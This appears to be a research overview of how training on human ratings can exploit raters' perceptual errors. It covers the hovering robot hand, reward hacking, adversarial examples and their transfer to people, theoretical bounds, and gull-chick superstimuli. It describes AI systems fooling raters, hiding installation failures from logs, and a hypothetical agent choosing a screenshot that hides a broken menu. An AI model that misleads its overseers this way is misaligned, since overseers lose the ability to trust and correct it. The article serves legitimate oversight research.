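# Optimised stimuli that exploit the perception of human overseers and raters

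## How human ratings shape AI outputs and how perception can be exploited

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgement. People called raters look at a picture, listen to a voice or read an answer, then score it or choose the better of two, and training changes the system so that its outputs score higher. Overseers inspect what a system produces or does in order to approve, correct or stop it. Both rely on their eyes and ears, which make mistakes, so they can approve an output that only seems good. Evidence on how far optimisation can find and use such mistakes comes from machine learning theory, animal behaviour, neuroscience, vision science and experiments with raters, and no single research field has tested the whole question.

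The standard example is a simulated robot hand that researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp objects, using human ratings. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains that the raters saw flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, from only one camera angle. Viewers have to infer depth from such an image, so a hand hovering in front of a ball can look nearly the same as a hand closed around it.

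Training rewarded the hovering because it rewarded whatever raters chose, and they chose clips that looked like a grasp. OpenAI responded by drawing thick white lines into the scene to make depth easier to judge. Its account, a short paragraph with an animation, doesn't report how many raters were fooled, for how long, or how well the lines worked. The case therefore shows that training on human ratings can produce behaviour that fools raters, but not how often this happens.

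### From comparisons to a trained model

The general method behind the hand is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games as test cases. Training begins with an agent acting in its environment, at first randomly, while software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.

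A rater then compares two clips shown side by side. The interface in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) has four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The contractors in these experiments had read a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds on the average pair. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" responses are left out of the data.

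The choices then train a reward model, a network that predicts how raters would score an output. It gives each clip a number, R, and turns the two numbers into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater prefers A; if A's score is 2 points higher, it predicts 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting it until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), reports that it is still the usual one for language models.

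In the last step, reinforcement learning updates the policy, the part of the system that selects what to do or produce, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The new behaviour provides new clips, and the cycle repeats. Raters see very little of this behaviour. OpenAI's simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a rater's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Leike and colleagues estimate that a person has to review around 0.1% of the behaviour. The reward model scores the rest, so a mistake that raters make consistently in the comparisons also affects the scores for behaviour that no person sees.

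Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the better clip. That handles lapses of attention, which fall in both directions and average out over many comparisons. But if a real grasp and a hovering hand look alike, every rater errs in the same direction, and a thousand more ratings from the same camera would only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score the two clips equally. The reward would then not favour the real grasp, and hovering is presumably easier to learn.

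For language models, developers add an earlier stage in which they fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. They also add a penalty during the policy update for drifting away from that starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the improvement is real or only apparent. Newer variants replace people in parts of the process with another AI system's verdicts or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also traces this shift.

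Pictures and voices seldom allow such a check, so developers still rely on human eyes and ears for much of the judgement. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes between pairs of generated images, then used it to train two image generators. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) had people rate synthetic dialogues for intonation, pacing, expressiveness and overall likeness to a human speaker, and built a reward model from the ratings. Listeners who compared the resulting voice model with its predecessor judged it more natural on 82% of test samples. *REAL* (2026) explains that speech developers want reward models to stand in for listeners because large-scale listening tests are slow and expensive. Since people both supply the judgements that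 train the reward model and test the finished product, the same perceptual error can go unnoticed at both stages.

### What counts as perceptual exploitation

Perceptual exploitation occurs when an error in how a person sees or hears an output raises its rating without a matching rise in a reference judgement. Identifying it therefore requires a reference judgement, meaning a more trustworthy verdict than the rating, such as a known answer or an inspection without a time limit. For the simulated hand, the reference is the simulator's record of whether the fingers touch the object.

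*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a theoretical paper on raters who see only part of what they judge, measures how much raters overrate outputs. Overestimation error is the value a rater assigns minus the true value, or zero if the rater was right or too harsh. When outputs are either right or wrong, the average error is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, and raters approve 10 of the wrong ones. The average overestimation error is 10 in 100, or 10%. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, is 10 in 40, or 25%.

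A gap of this kind shows that raters erred, but not why. The post lists as possible reasons that the rater lacks expertise, lacks time or has an incomplete view. Only some of these errors are perceptual, and the cleanest way to test for them is to make the output easier to perceive and change nothing else, for example by adding a second camera, slowing the clip down or enlarging the picture. If approval falls, perception was at fault. OpenAI's white lines were an informal version of this test.

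The hand example combines missing information with a perceptual error. The picture lacked the information needed to judge the grasp, but the raters saw one anyway. If they had noticed the ambiguity, they could have pressed "can't tell", assuming the interface was the usual one. A second camera would have revealed the mistake, but an illusion that persists even with a full view needs a different remedy. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting incomplete views among the problems that better procedure could fix and the fact that people can be misled among the fundamental limits of the method.

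Several other ways of winning undeserved approval leave perception intact:

- **A false claim, clearly perceived.** One dataset that Liu and colleagues use as an example contains the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another Cyril Ramaphosa. The rater in the dataset preferred the correct answer, Ramaphosa. A rater who chose Zuma would have read every letter correctly and lacked the knowledge.
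- **Flattery.** A chatbot agrees with a political opinion that the rater has just voiced, and the rater likes the answer for it. Researchers call this sycophancy.
- **Argued persuasion.** A model defends a wrong answer with a run of plausible reasons, and the rater follows the reasons to the wrong conclusion.

These distinctions are less clear in speech. A steady, assured voice may raise the rating of a wrong answer even though the listener hears both the words and the tone correctly, which is closer to persuasion than to mishearing. Naturalness is a harder case because, if the goal is for a voice to sound human, the listener's impression is the quality itself, and there may be no separate fact for the listener to get wrong. Listeners' ratings are also not very consistent. When Shen and colleagues randomly split the raters of each recording into two groups, the groups' average scores correlated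 at about 0.53.

Perceptual exploitation also differs from the more familiar failure in which a policy exploits the reward model. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as a rising reward while people judge the images to be worse, so the error lies in the reward model and not in human perception. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on several rewards and got garish colours, warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. They then assembled 202 pairs of images, each containing one that people judged sound and one they judged visibly flawed. A widely used model of human preferences scored the sound image higher in only 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The Pong player that Leike and colleagues describe is another example.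 After human feedback stopped early in training, it began hitting the ball back and forth endlessly, because the reward model was unreliable in situations that no rater had judged.

The two failures can occur together. Ban and colleagues found that a reward model built from votes largely failed to detect whether an image contained every object the user had asked for. When they trained one generator on that reward alone, an AI judge preferred its images to the starting model's in only 27% of comparisons. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a similar result, in which an image that did not follow its prompt received a high reward for visually appealing artifacts. The reward models may have learned badly from good votes, or voters may have overlooked missing objects when the picture was pretty, or noticed and not minded. Only overlooking the objects would be a perceptual error, and none of these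 experiments separates it from the other explanations.

### Three routes to a misleading output

Selection can produce such outputs without any intention behind them. Training on human feedback generates varied outputs and reinforces those that score well, including those whose scores were too high. No part of the system needs to represent the rater. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the hand or DeepMind's (2020) retelling requires a plan, though the wording of both suggests one. OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators", and DeepMind of an agent that learned to fool an evaluator. *When Your AIs Deceive You* also calls such cases deception, but defines it as systematically causing false beliefs, whether or not the system aims to do so.

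An agent could also search for misleading outputs deliberately. For example, a coding agent that has to send its overseer a screenshot of a finished web page might have some model of what the overseer notices, try several window sizes, and submit the screenshot in which a broken menu is hardest to see. Unlike selection during training, this requires the agent to have a goal that approval serves and a way to predict what a person will miss. Selection could produce an identical screenshot, so the output alone doesn't show whether the agent searched for it deliberately.

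The misleading stimulus can also come from an outsider rather than the AI system. The same post describes a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond and the overseer watches through one camera. A thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, and the overseer sees a diamond and approves.

### Adversarial examples

The most developed techniques for making misleading inputs come from attacks on artificial classifiers. An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a classifier, artificial or human, give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a well-known case in which a network correctly recognised a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change to the image too faint for people to see. The method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's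 error, then adjusts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it.

Tiny changes to many pixels can flip a classifier's answer if they all push its total in the same direction. For example, a classifier might judge a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by multiplying each pixel by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02 and adding up the results. A total above zero means "cat". If the picture's total is −1, the classifier treats it as having a 27% chance of being a cat. Shifting each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to +1, which means a 73% chance. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02, so flipping the answer with changes this small requires optimisation to find the right direction for each pixel.

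An optimiser without limits could paint a cat into the image, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change it may make. *Parseval Networks* (2017) covers the two usual versions in one definition. One caps the change to any single pixel, at 0.01 in the example. The other caps the total change over the image, calculated by squaring every pixel's change, adding the squares and taking the square root. In the example, the total is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. Turning one black pixel white and leaving the rest untouched also gives a total of 1, but that pixel's change is 100 times the per-pixel cap. A total budget therefore permits strong local marks that a per-pixel budget forbids. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes the same contrast between two early attack methods.

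Both budgets measure changes to pixel values, which correspond only roughly to how visible the changes are. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), a larger budget fools the classifier more often but makes the change easier for a person to detect. For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues used a per-pixel budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. For handwritten digits, they used budgets of up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range. At 0.25, one network misread 89.4% of the digits, though people could still read them easily.

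Attackers who lack access to the system they want to mislead can optimise an input against a substitute and rely on transfer, which occurs when an input made to mislead one system also misleads another. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between an ordinary digit classifier and one trained on adversarial examples to make it less sensitive to small changes. Examples made against the ordinary network misled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and examples made against the adversarially trained network misled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The two networks had similar designs and were trained on the same digits, so they resembled each other much more closely than either resembles a person. Transfer is still the natural way to attack human vision with these methods, because nobody can compute, pixel by pixel, which change would push a brain towards the wrong answer.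 The alternative is to show people many candidates and keep the ones they approve, which is slower but is already part of human feedback training.

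## Theoretical arguments that optimisation finds raters' errors

Selection alone can turn harmless rating errors into a bias, whatever causes the errors. To see why, treat each rating as a sum:

rating = quality + error

An output can get the highest rating because it is good or because the rater overrated it, and usually both are true. Suppose that each rating is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25, so a typical error is half as large as a typical difference in quality. The ratings then have a variance of 1.25, or a standard deviation of 1.12.

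On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 1,000 outputs scores about 3.24 × 1.12 = 3.6. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in ratings and, with normal distributions, also 80% of the best-rated output's score on average. That is 2.9 points of quality and 0.7 of error. The errors roughly cancel out across all 1,000 outputs, but the rater overrates the best-rated one about 19 times in 20.

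This is a mild problem. A rater who made no errors would have picked an output of quality 3.24, so the errors reduce the possible gain by about a tenth. Selecting from more outputs still improves quality, though the rating exaggerates the improvement. The best-rated of a million outputs scores 5.4, of which 4.3 is quality. However, perceptual errors may not follow a bell curve, and they may be related to quality.

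### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If errors have sufficiently heavy tails, quality has much lighter ones and the two are independent, then as the required rating rises, the average quality of the outputs that pass eventually falls back to the average of all outputs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

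If the errors in the example above have the same variance of 0.25 but follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the best-rated of 1,000 outputs has a quality between 1.6 and 1.7 instead of 2.9. The best-rated of a million typically has a rating of around 34 and a quality of about 0.1, because the output with the largest error gets the highest rating.

Developers usually guard against this by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, but this can fail too when tails are heavy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is than the starting model to produce an output, and averages this over the trained model's outputs. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs from the starting model gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, the unit used when the logarithm is natural.

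A policy can raise its average rating by 1 point or more by producing an output with an error above 10 one time in ten, or an error above 1,000 one time in a thousand. With the heavy-tailed errors, the penalty is about 0.7 nats for the first option and less than 0.02 for the second. The penalty shrinks as the errors become more extreme, so it can't prevent them. With normally distributed errors, it is about 20 nats for the first option and 2,000 for the second, which is enough to prevent extreme errors.

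The theorem, taken literally, seems a poor fit for human ratings because it requires larger errors than raters are likely to make. On a scale from 1 to 10, no error exceeds 9, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Scores inferred from comparisons between two outputs have no fixed limit, but a large gap requires raters to agree almost unanimously. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 4.6 points means that raters choose the overrated output 99% of the time, and a gap of 9.2 means 99.99%. A few careless answers would keep the gap well below that.

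A limited rating scale cannot distinguish between outputs that all get the top rating. If one output in 1,000 is excellent and five in 1,000 only look excellent, five sixths of the top-rated outputs only look excellent, and selecting harder for high ratings doesn't change that proportion. The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball is probably closer to this case than to one where the rating error has no limit.

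Kwa and colleagues also tested reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results mostly pointed to light tails. Using the best string from the search 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. Nobody has measured the tails of human perceptual error in a comparable way.

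Light tails are not enough if error depends on quality. In an example from the same paper, the rater judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors about middling ones (quality between −1 and 1). Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, an extreme rating is much more likely to come from a badly misjudged middling output than from an extremely good one, so the quality of the selected outputs levels off at no more than 1. Perceptual errors plausibly have this structure, because a dim or awkwardly angled picture of a finished grasp is much easier to misjudge than a clear one.

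Dependence may also explain a result from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human raters, and smaller models learned to imitate it. As optimisation against an imitator continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Independent light-tailed errors would not produce that fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with high error also tend to have features that make them worse.

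### What raters cannot see

Raters can also share a blind spot, as they did with the robot hand. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the AI system has full information about its situation, while the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file or a camera image. The rater uses the observation to assign probabilities to what may have happened, and judges the output by its average value under those probabilities. With unlimited ratings, standard training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater on average.

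The size of the mistake follows from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose that no behaviour is both the best and the best-looking. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one then lowers true value and raises apparent value. By the identity, the rater must now overestimate the system more, underestimate it less, or both. The paper calls it deceptive inflation when overestimation and apparent value both rise, and overjustification when underestimation falls and the system gives up true value to make a good impression. The theorem guarantees at least one of these failures, provided that what happens fully determines what the rater sees.

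In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then tries to install the software package CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can let error messages appear in the log or suppress them, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point because the user wants to know about it. The second installation succeeds half the time. If it fails silently, the rater sees only that the driver installation worked. The rater thinks it 90% likely that the agent stopped there, worth 1 point, and 10% likely that it hid a failure, worth −5 in total. The rater therefore values the silent failure at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 points.

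In a second example, the log shows only errors by default, so the absence of a message can mean success. The agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and then tries to add the NumPy package. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and the chance of success is again one half. A sceptical rater who sees no message thinks success is only 10% likely. The agent can prove success with a long log, but the user loses 1 point by reading it.

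| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| NumPy, ordinary log | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| NumPy, long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Training leads the system to hide errors in the first case (deceptive inflation) and to produce a long log in the second (overjustification). More suspicion would help in the first case, but training would stop favouring concealment only if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely. In the second case, the rater's suspicion causes the problem. A rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, because they would correctly judge what an empty log implied. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic.

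The examples concern logs, but the proof lets the rater's belief be any set of probabilities, however the rater arrives at it. It therefore also covers a viewer who looks at a flat image and overestimates the probability that a grasp is real, and even a viewer who sees the whole scene but misperceives it. The theorem cannot predict what a rater will believe. Whether training exploits a particular illusion depends on how strong the illusion is and how much easier it is to fake the result than to achieve it, and both need to be measured experimentally.

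### Why many dimensions help an optimiser

Selection and blind spots explain why training keeps a misleading output once it turns up. An optimiser that can calculate which changes mislead a viewer can produce such an output directly. In the earlier example of a grey picture, the classifier's total was a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of equal size. A change aligned with the weights moved the total 100 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, and this factor is the square root of the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so an aligned change would move the total about 388 times as far as a typical random one.

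The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents this effect as a possible cause of adversarial examples in image classification. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed it to replace earlier explanations based on the high non-linearity of neural networks. They argued that even a weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes this, arguing that adversarial examples exist when a classifier's boundary lies close to the data, regardless of how many dimensions the images have. It demonstrates this with images that have only two adjustable quantities. Many straight lines separate the two classes perfectly, but a badly tilted one passes very near some of the images. A larger picture also usually contains more evidence for the right answer, so the distance to the boundary can grow along with the effect of an aligned change.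 The factor of 388 therefore measures the advantage of informed over random changes, and it doesn't show that a small informed change can alter anyone's answer.

How close people's boundaries lie to ordinary images is unknown, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers an indirect comparison. For a given class, the researchers repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network confidently assigned it to that class, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. With 150,528 input values, the images varied in over 130,000 directions for a standard image classifier and over 135,000 for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Natural photographs of a single kind of thing varied in about 20. If a network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every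 picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks trained on small images, those with smaller regions resisted adversarial changes better.

The figure of about 20 dimensions describes collections of photographs, and nobody tested which images people would accept. People also recognise cats in cartoons, in clouds and through heavy static, so human categories may have more dimensions than that. If they had only about 20, the geometric argument would apply to people far less. A fair comparison would start from noise and search for everything that a person confidently calls a cat, but this search is much harder to do with a person than with a network.

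### Errors near every input

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect nearby errors to something easier to measure, the error rate on noisy pictures. Take a picture that a classifier labels correctly, add random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

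distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a share μ of the standard normal distribution lies. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so noise of σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, but the size of the noise depends on it. In a small colour image of 3,072 values, a typical noisy version lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away from the original, 24 times as far as the nearest error. In an image of 150,528 values it lies 39 away, about 167 times as far. A few mistakes on heavily degraded pictures thus imply a mistake very close to the clean one.

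Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance to neural networks' nearest errors fairly well, even though the networks' boundaries are not flat. For one image it predicted 0.246 and they found an error at 0.189; for another it predicted 0.081 and they found one at 0.159. They also had a guarantee that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier has error rate μ, at least half of the noisy pictures are no farther from an error than the distance the formula gives. Errors are farther away with a flat boundary than with any other shape. The guarantee applies to pictures that are already noisy, whereas raters usually look at clean ones.

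Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar bound for the artificial task of telling apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post about whether training can remove such errors, describes a network from this work that made no mistakes on 10 million random test points, even though its boundary had the wrong shape and misclassified points therefore existed on the spheres.

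People also misidentify some noisy pictures, but this alone does not show that they have nearby errors. The proofs require that noise leave the correct answer unchanged, which fails once the noise hides the object. They also treat the errors as a fixed set of pictures, whereas a person may answer differently when shown the same picture again. Someone who presses the wrong button on 1% of trials, regardless of the picture, has an error rate of 1% but no particular picture that reliably misleads them. Only repeatable errors count, so an experimenter would have to show people the same noisy pictures several times to separate these errors from lapses. Even then, the result would show that a nearby error exists without showing how to find it.

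### What an optimiser can learn about a person

Whether an optimiser can find an error depends on what information it can get about the viewer. With full access to an artificial network, it can compute the effect of every pixel and use the whole advantage of 388, but it has no such access to a brain.

The optimiser can instead use a substitute, even a poor one. Suppose that a person's response were also a weighted sum, and that the substitute's weights had a correlation of only 0.05 with the person's. A change computed on the substitute would then move the person's response 0.05 × 388, or about 19 times as far as a typical random change. Some transfer to people could therefore occur without a close resemblance between brains and networks, though the effect on people would be much weaker than the effect on the substitute.

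Training on human feedback creates a substitute for the raters, the reward model, to which an optimiser has full access. An output optimised against the reward model may exploit an error that the raters do not share, but if the model learned the error from the raters, the output can mislead them too.

An optimiser that has only ratings can try random changes and keep the one that people rate highest. The best of 1,000 moves a weighted-sum response 3.24 times as far as a typical random change, far less than 388 times. Learning the right direction for each value takes many comparisons, because each answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information. The 900 comparisons behind the simulated backflip could therefore reveal the correct sign for at most 900 values. Changing only those values would be √900 = 30 times as effective as a random change, but only if raters could notice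 the effect of altering a single value, which they can't.

Noise reduces the information further. If a third of the answers are wrong at random, each carries about 0.08 bits, and 900 answers carry about 74. That is far too little to specify a map of 150,528 pixel values, but enough to specify a simple trick. Singling out one output in a million takes 20 bits, and "hold the gripper between the camera and the ball" is a strategy of roughly that complexity. It also generalises, so a rating of one hovering clip gives information about all the others.

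Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved how much a given number of comparisons can achieve. Their model resembles the selection example at the start, with normally distributed rewards that are independent between outputs. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence in nats and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and if every output is a possible answer to every prompt, then

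gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

When K is large and σ is 1, the limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by little more than a third. This is because ratings give no information about outputs that nobody compared, so training can only select among outputs that appeared in the comparisons.

The same proof works if perceptual error replaces reward. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and are independent between outputs, optimising on ratings alone can raise the average error to at most 1.9 with 600 comparisons and 2.6 with 300,000. Independence is the weakest assumption, because real outputs share features such as a camera angle, so learning about the error in one output reveals something about the errors in many others.

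Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the gain grew with M much as predicted, even when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The labels came from a large reward model rather than people, and the noise was random. An illusion that affects all raters equally would not appear as noise, because it would bias all their labels in the same way.

### The dispute over targeted manipulation

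Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, compares people with neural networks and argues that people may behave sensibly only within a small, poorly defined range of inputs, with a great deal of bad behaviour just outside it. If so, keeping humans in charge of an AI system doesn't by itself make the system safe. Dai's concern includes values and arguments as well as perception. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) worries that AI could generate video, audio and text aimed at a particular person's brain, and treats adversarial examples as a hint that such precise control is possible. The experimental effect described in the talk is small, a bias of 2 to 3% in people's choices between slightly altered images.

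Both positions require more than training being able to find some of people's errors. The errors must also be numerous, close to ordinary inputs and steerable towards a chosen result. Artificial networks' errors have all three properties, and a brain's might too, because it also learned from examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected such errors to persist in any network trained by current methods. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop human feedback training, thought that a large enough network with enough data could probably learn to avoid them. Salvatore and colleagues measured class regions of about 250 dimensions in even the most resistant networks, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of the same small size. So far this favours Yudkowsky's view, but only for artificial networks.

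One objection is that nobody can compute how each small change to an image would alter a person's response. This is a good objection to the idea that pixel-level changes could control people in general. It is stronger for a particular individual, because an optimiser has few ratings from that person and no accurate model to use in their place. It is weak against coarse tricks, because the robot hand's trick worked without access to anyone's brain.

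Another reply is that people can look again and reflect. Quick intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and people pause when the two conflict. One commenter on the post adds that people handle unfamiliar situations through language, experiment and discussion, not just through their visual system. Dai accepts that this helps but points out that both kinds of thinking can err in the same direction, or one can be confident enough to override the other.

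In the selection example, averaging two looks with independent errors halves the error variance and raises the quality of the top-rated of 1,000 outputs from 2.9 to 3.1. A second look that repeats the first error changes nothing. This is the case with the hovering hand, since staring longer at the same flat image adds no depth information. Raters also need a reason to look again, and an output that looks right doesn't give them one. The contractors in the early robot and Atari experiments spent three to five seconds on each pair, so they had little time to reconsider.

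A third reply is that human reactions tend to return to normal patterns. It arose in discussions of a proposed system in which many people each answer a small part of a question and pass their results on. A strange input may make one person respond oddly, but the next person responds more normally, and the disturbance fades. To persist, a flashing pattern that took over its viewers would have to make each of them reproduce it accurately. Influences that survive the chain should therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour.

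This argument is reasonable for long chains and for overseers who work with a system for weeks. It is less reassuring about ratings, because a rater's verdict enters the training data within seconds and stays there after the rater's perception returns to normal. The argument also suggests that exploitable responses seem more likely to come from exaggerated versions of things people already respond to than from meaningless patterns with strange effects. The exaggerated versions are also easier to find with ratings alone, because if the response keeps growing as a feature is exaggerated, every step of the search gets a higher rating.

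## Animal experiments with exaggerated stimuli

Experiments on animals show that some responses keep growing when a feature goes beyond its natural range, at least up to a point. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen used the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial stimulus that evokes a stronger response than the natural one. Many writers now call it a "superstimulus". The experimenters altered an object, counted responses and noted which version got the most, much like the process of training on human ratings.

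Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate responses depend on a few features of an object, called sign stimuli, and that the animal disregards the rest. A robin defending its territory attacks a tuft of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Male sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in spring, attacked crude models with red undersides much more than even lifelike models without red.

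These cases show that a crude imitation can work, but not that it works better than the real thing. To show that it works better, an experimenter has to compare the two. Tinbergen recommended following up tests of models by comparing the models with the live animal.

Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and in experiments they chased paper butterflies of every colour with equal vigour. They followed dark models more often than white ones, fluttering models more than gliding ones and near models more than distant ones. Improving any one of these features made up for a weakness in another, as if the effects added up to a single total. The males preferred yellow and blue when looking for flowers, so they could see colour but didn't use it in courtship. Male silver-washed fritillary butterflies responded more strongly when an experimenter made the flashing pattern of a female's wings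 faster than in nature, and they chose plain orange paper models over receptive females with natural markings.

### Gull chicks and the striped rod

Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at a red spot on the parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In an early test that Tinbergen describes, Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its red spot painted over in yellow. Two of the chicks pecked 66 times at the head with the spot and 26 times at the other.

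In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that the strongest stimulus for pecking in gull chicks was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looked nothing like a gull's head. They did not test the difference in response statistically, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, using a closely related species. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator and were about a day old on average. Each saw three models in random order: a card head in profile, a card head seen from below, and the rod. In 30 seconds the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, the profile 17.1 times and the view from below 16.2 times.

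The rod's 27% advantage over the profile was statistically clear. The view from below was included to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that a chick crouching under its parent sees the spot as a long, thin red mark. If this were right, the chicks should have pecked the view from below more than the profile, but they didn't.

A further experiment, with 22 chicks, added the rod's features to the card head one at a time.

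| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary card head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The four separate gains over the ordinary head add up to 11.0 pecks, close to the complete rod's gain of 10.5. When effects add up like this, someone with no theory of what the chick perceives would arrive at something like the rod by trying one change at a time and keeping each one that raised the count. With so few chicks, though, only the stripes had a clear effect by themselves.

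The size of the advantage depended heavily on the conditions. In another experiment, 22 chicks saw the ordinary head, the rod and four heads that each had three of the rod's features. The rod got 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ordinary head received almost twice as many pecks as in the previous experiment. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks respond at close to their maximum once enough features are present, but this doesn't explain the high count for the ordinary head, which had none of them. Tinbergen had warned that a weak model can benefit from the after-effect of a strong one shown before it. That may have happened here, since five of the six models were strong, although the chicks had breaks between trials.

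Side-by-side presentation produced much larger differences. Ten chicks chose between two red strips of card, one plain and one with three white stripes, each 3 millimetres wide. They pecked the striped one 16.3 times on average and the plain one 1.4 times. A chick can only peck in one place at a time, so even a moderate preference can decide most of its pecks. Similarly, when raters have to choose one of two outputs, outputs that look slightly but consistently better could win most of the comparisons.

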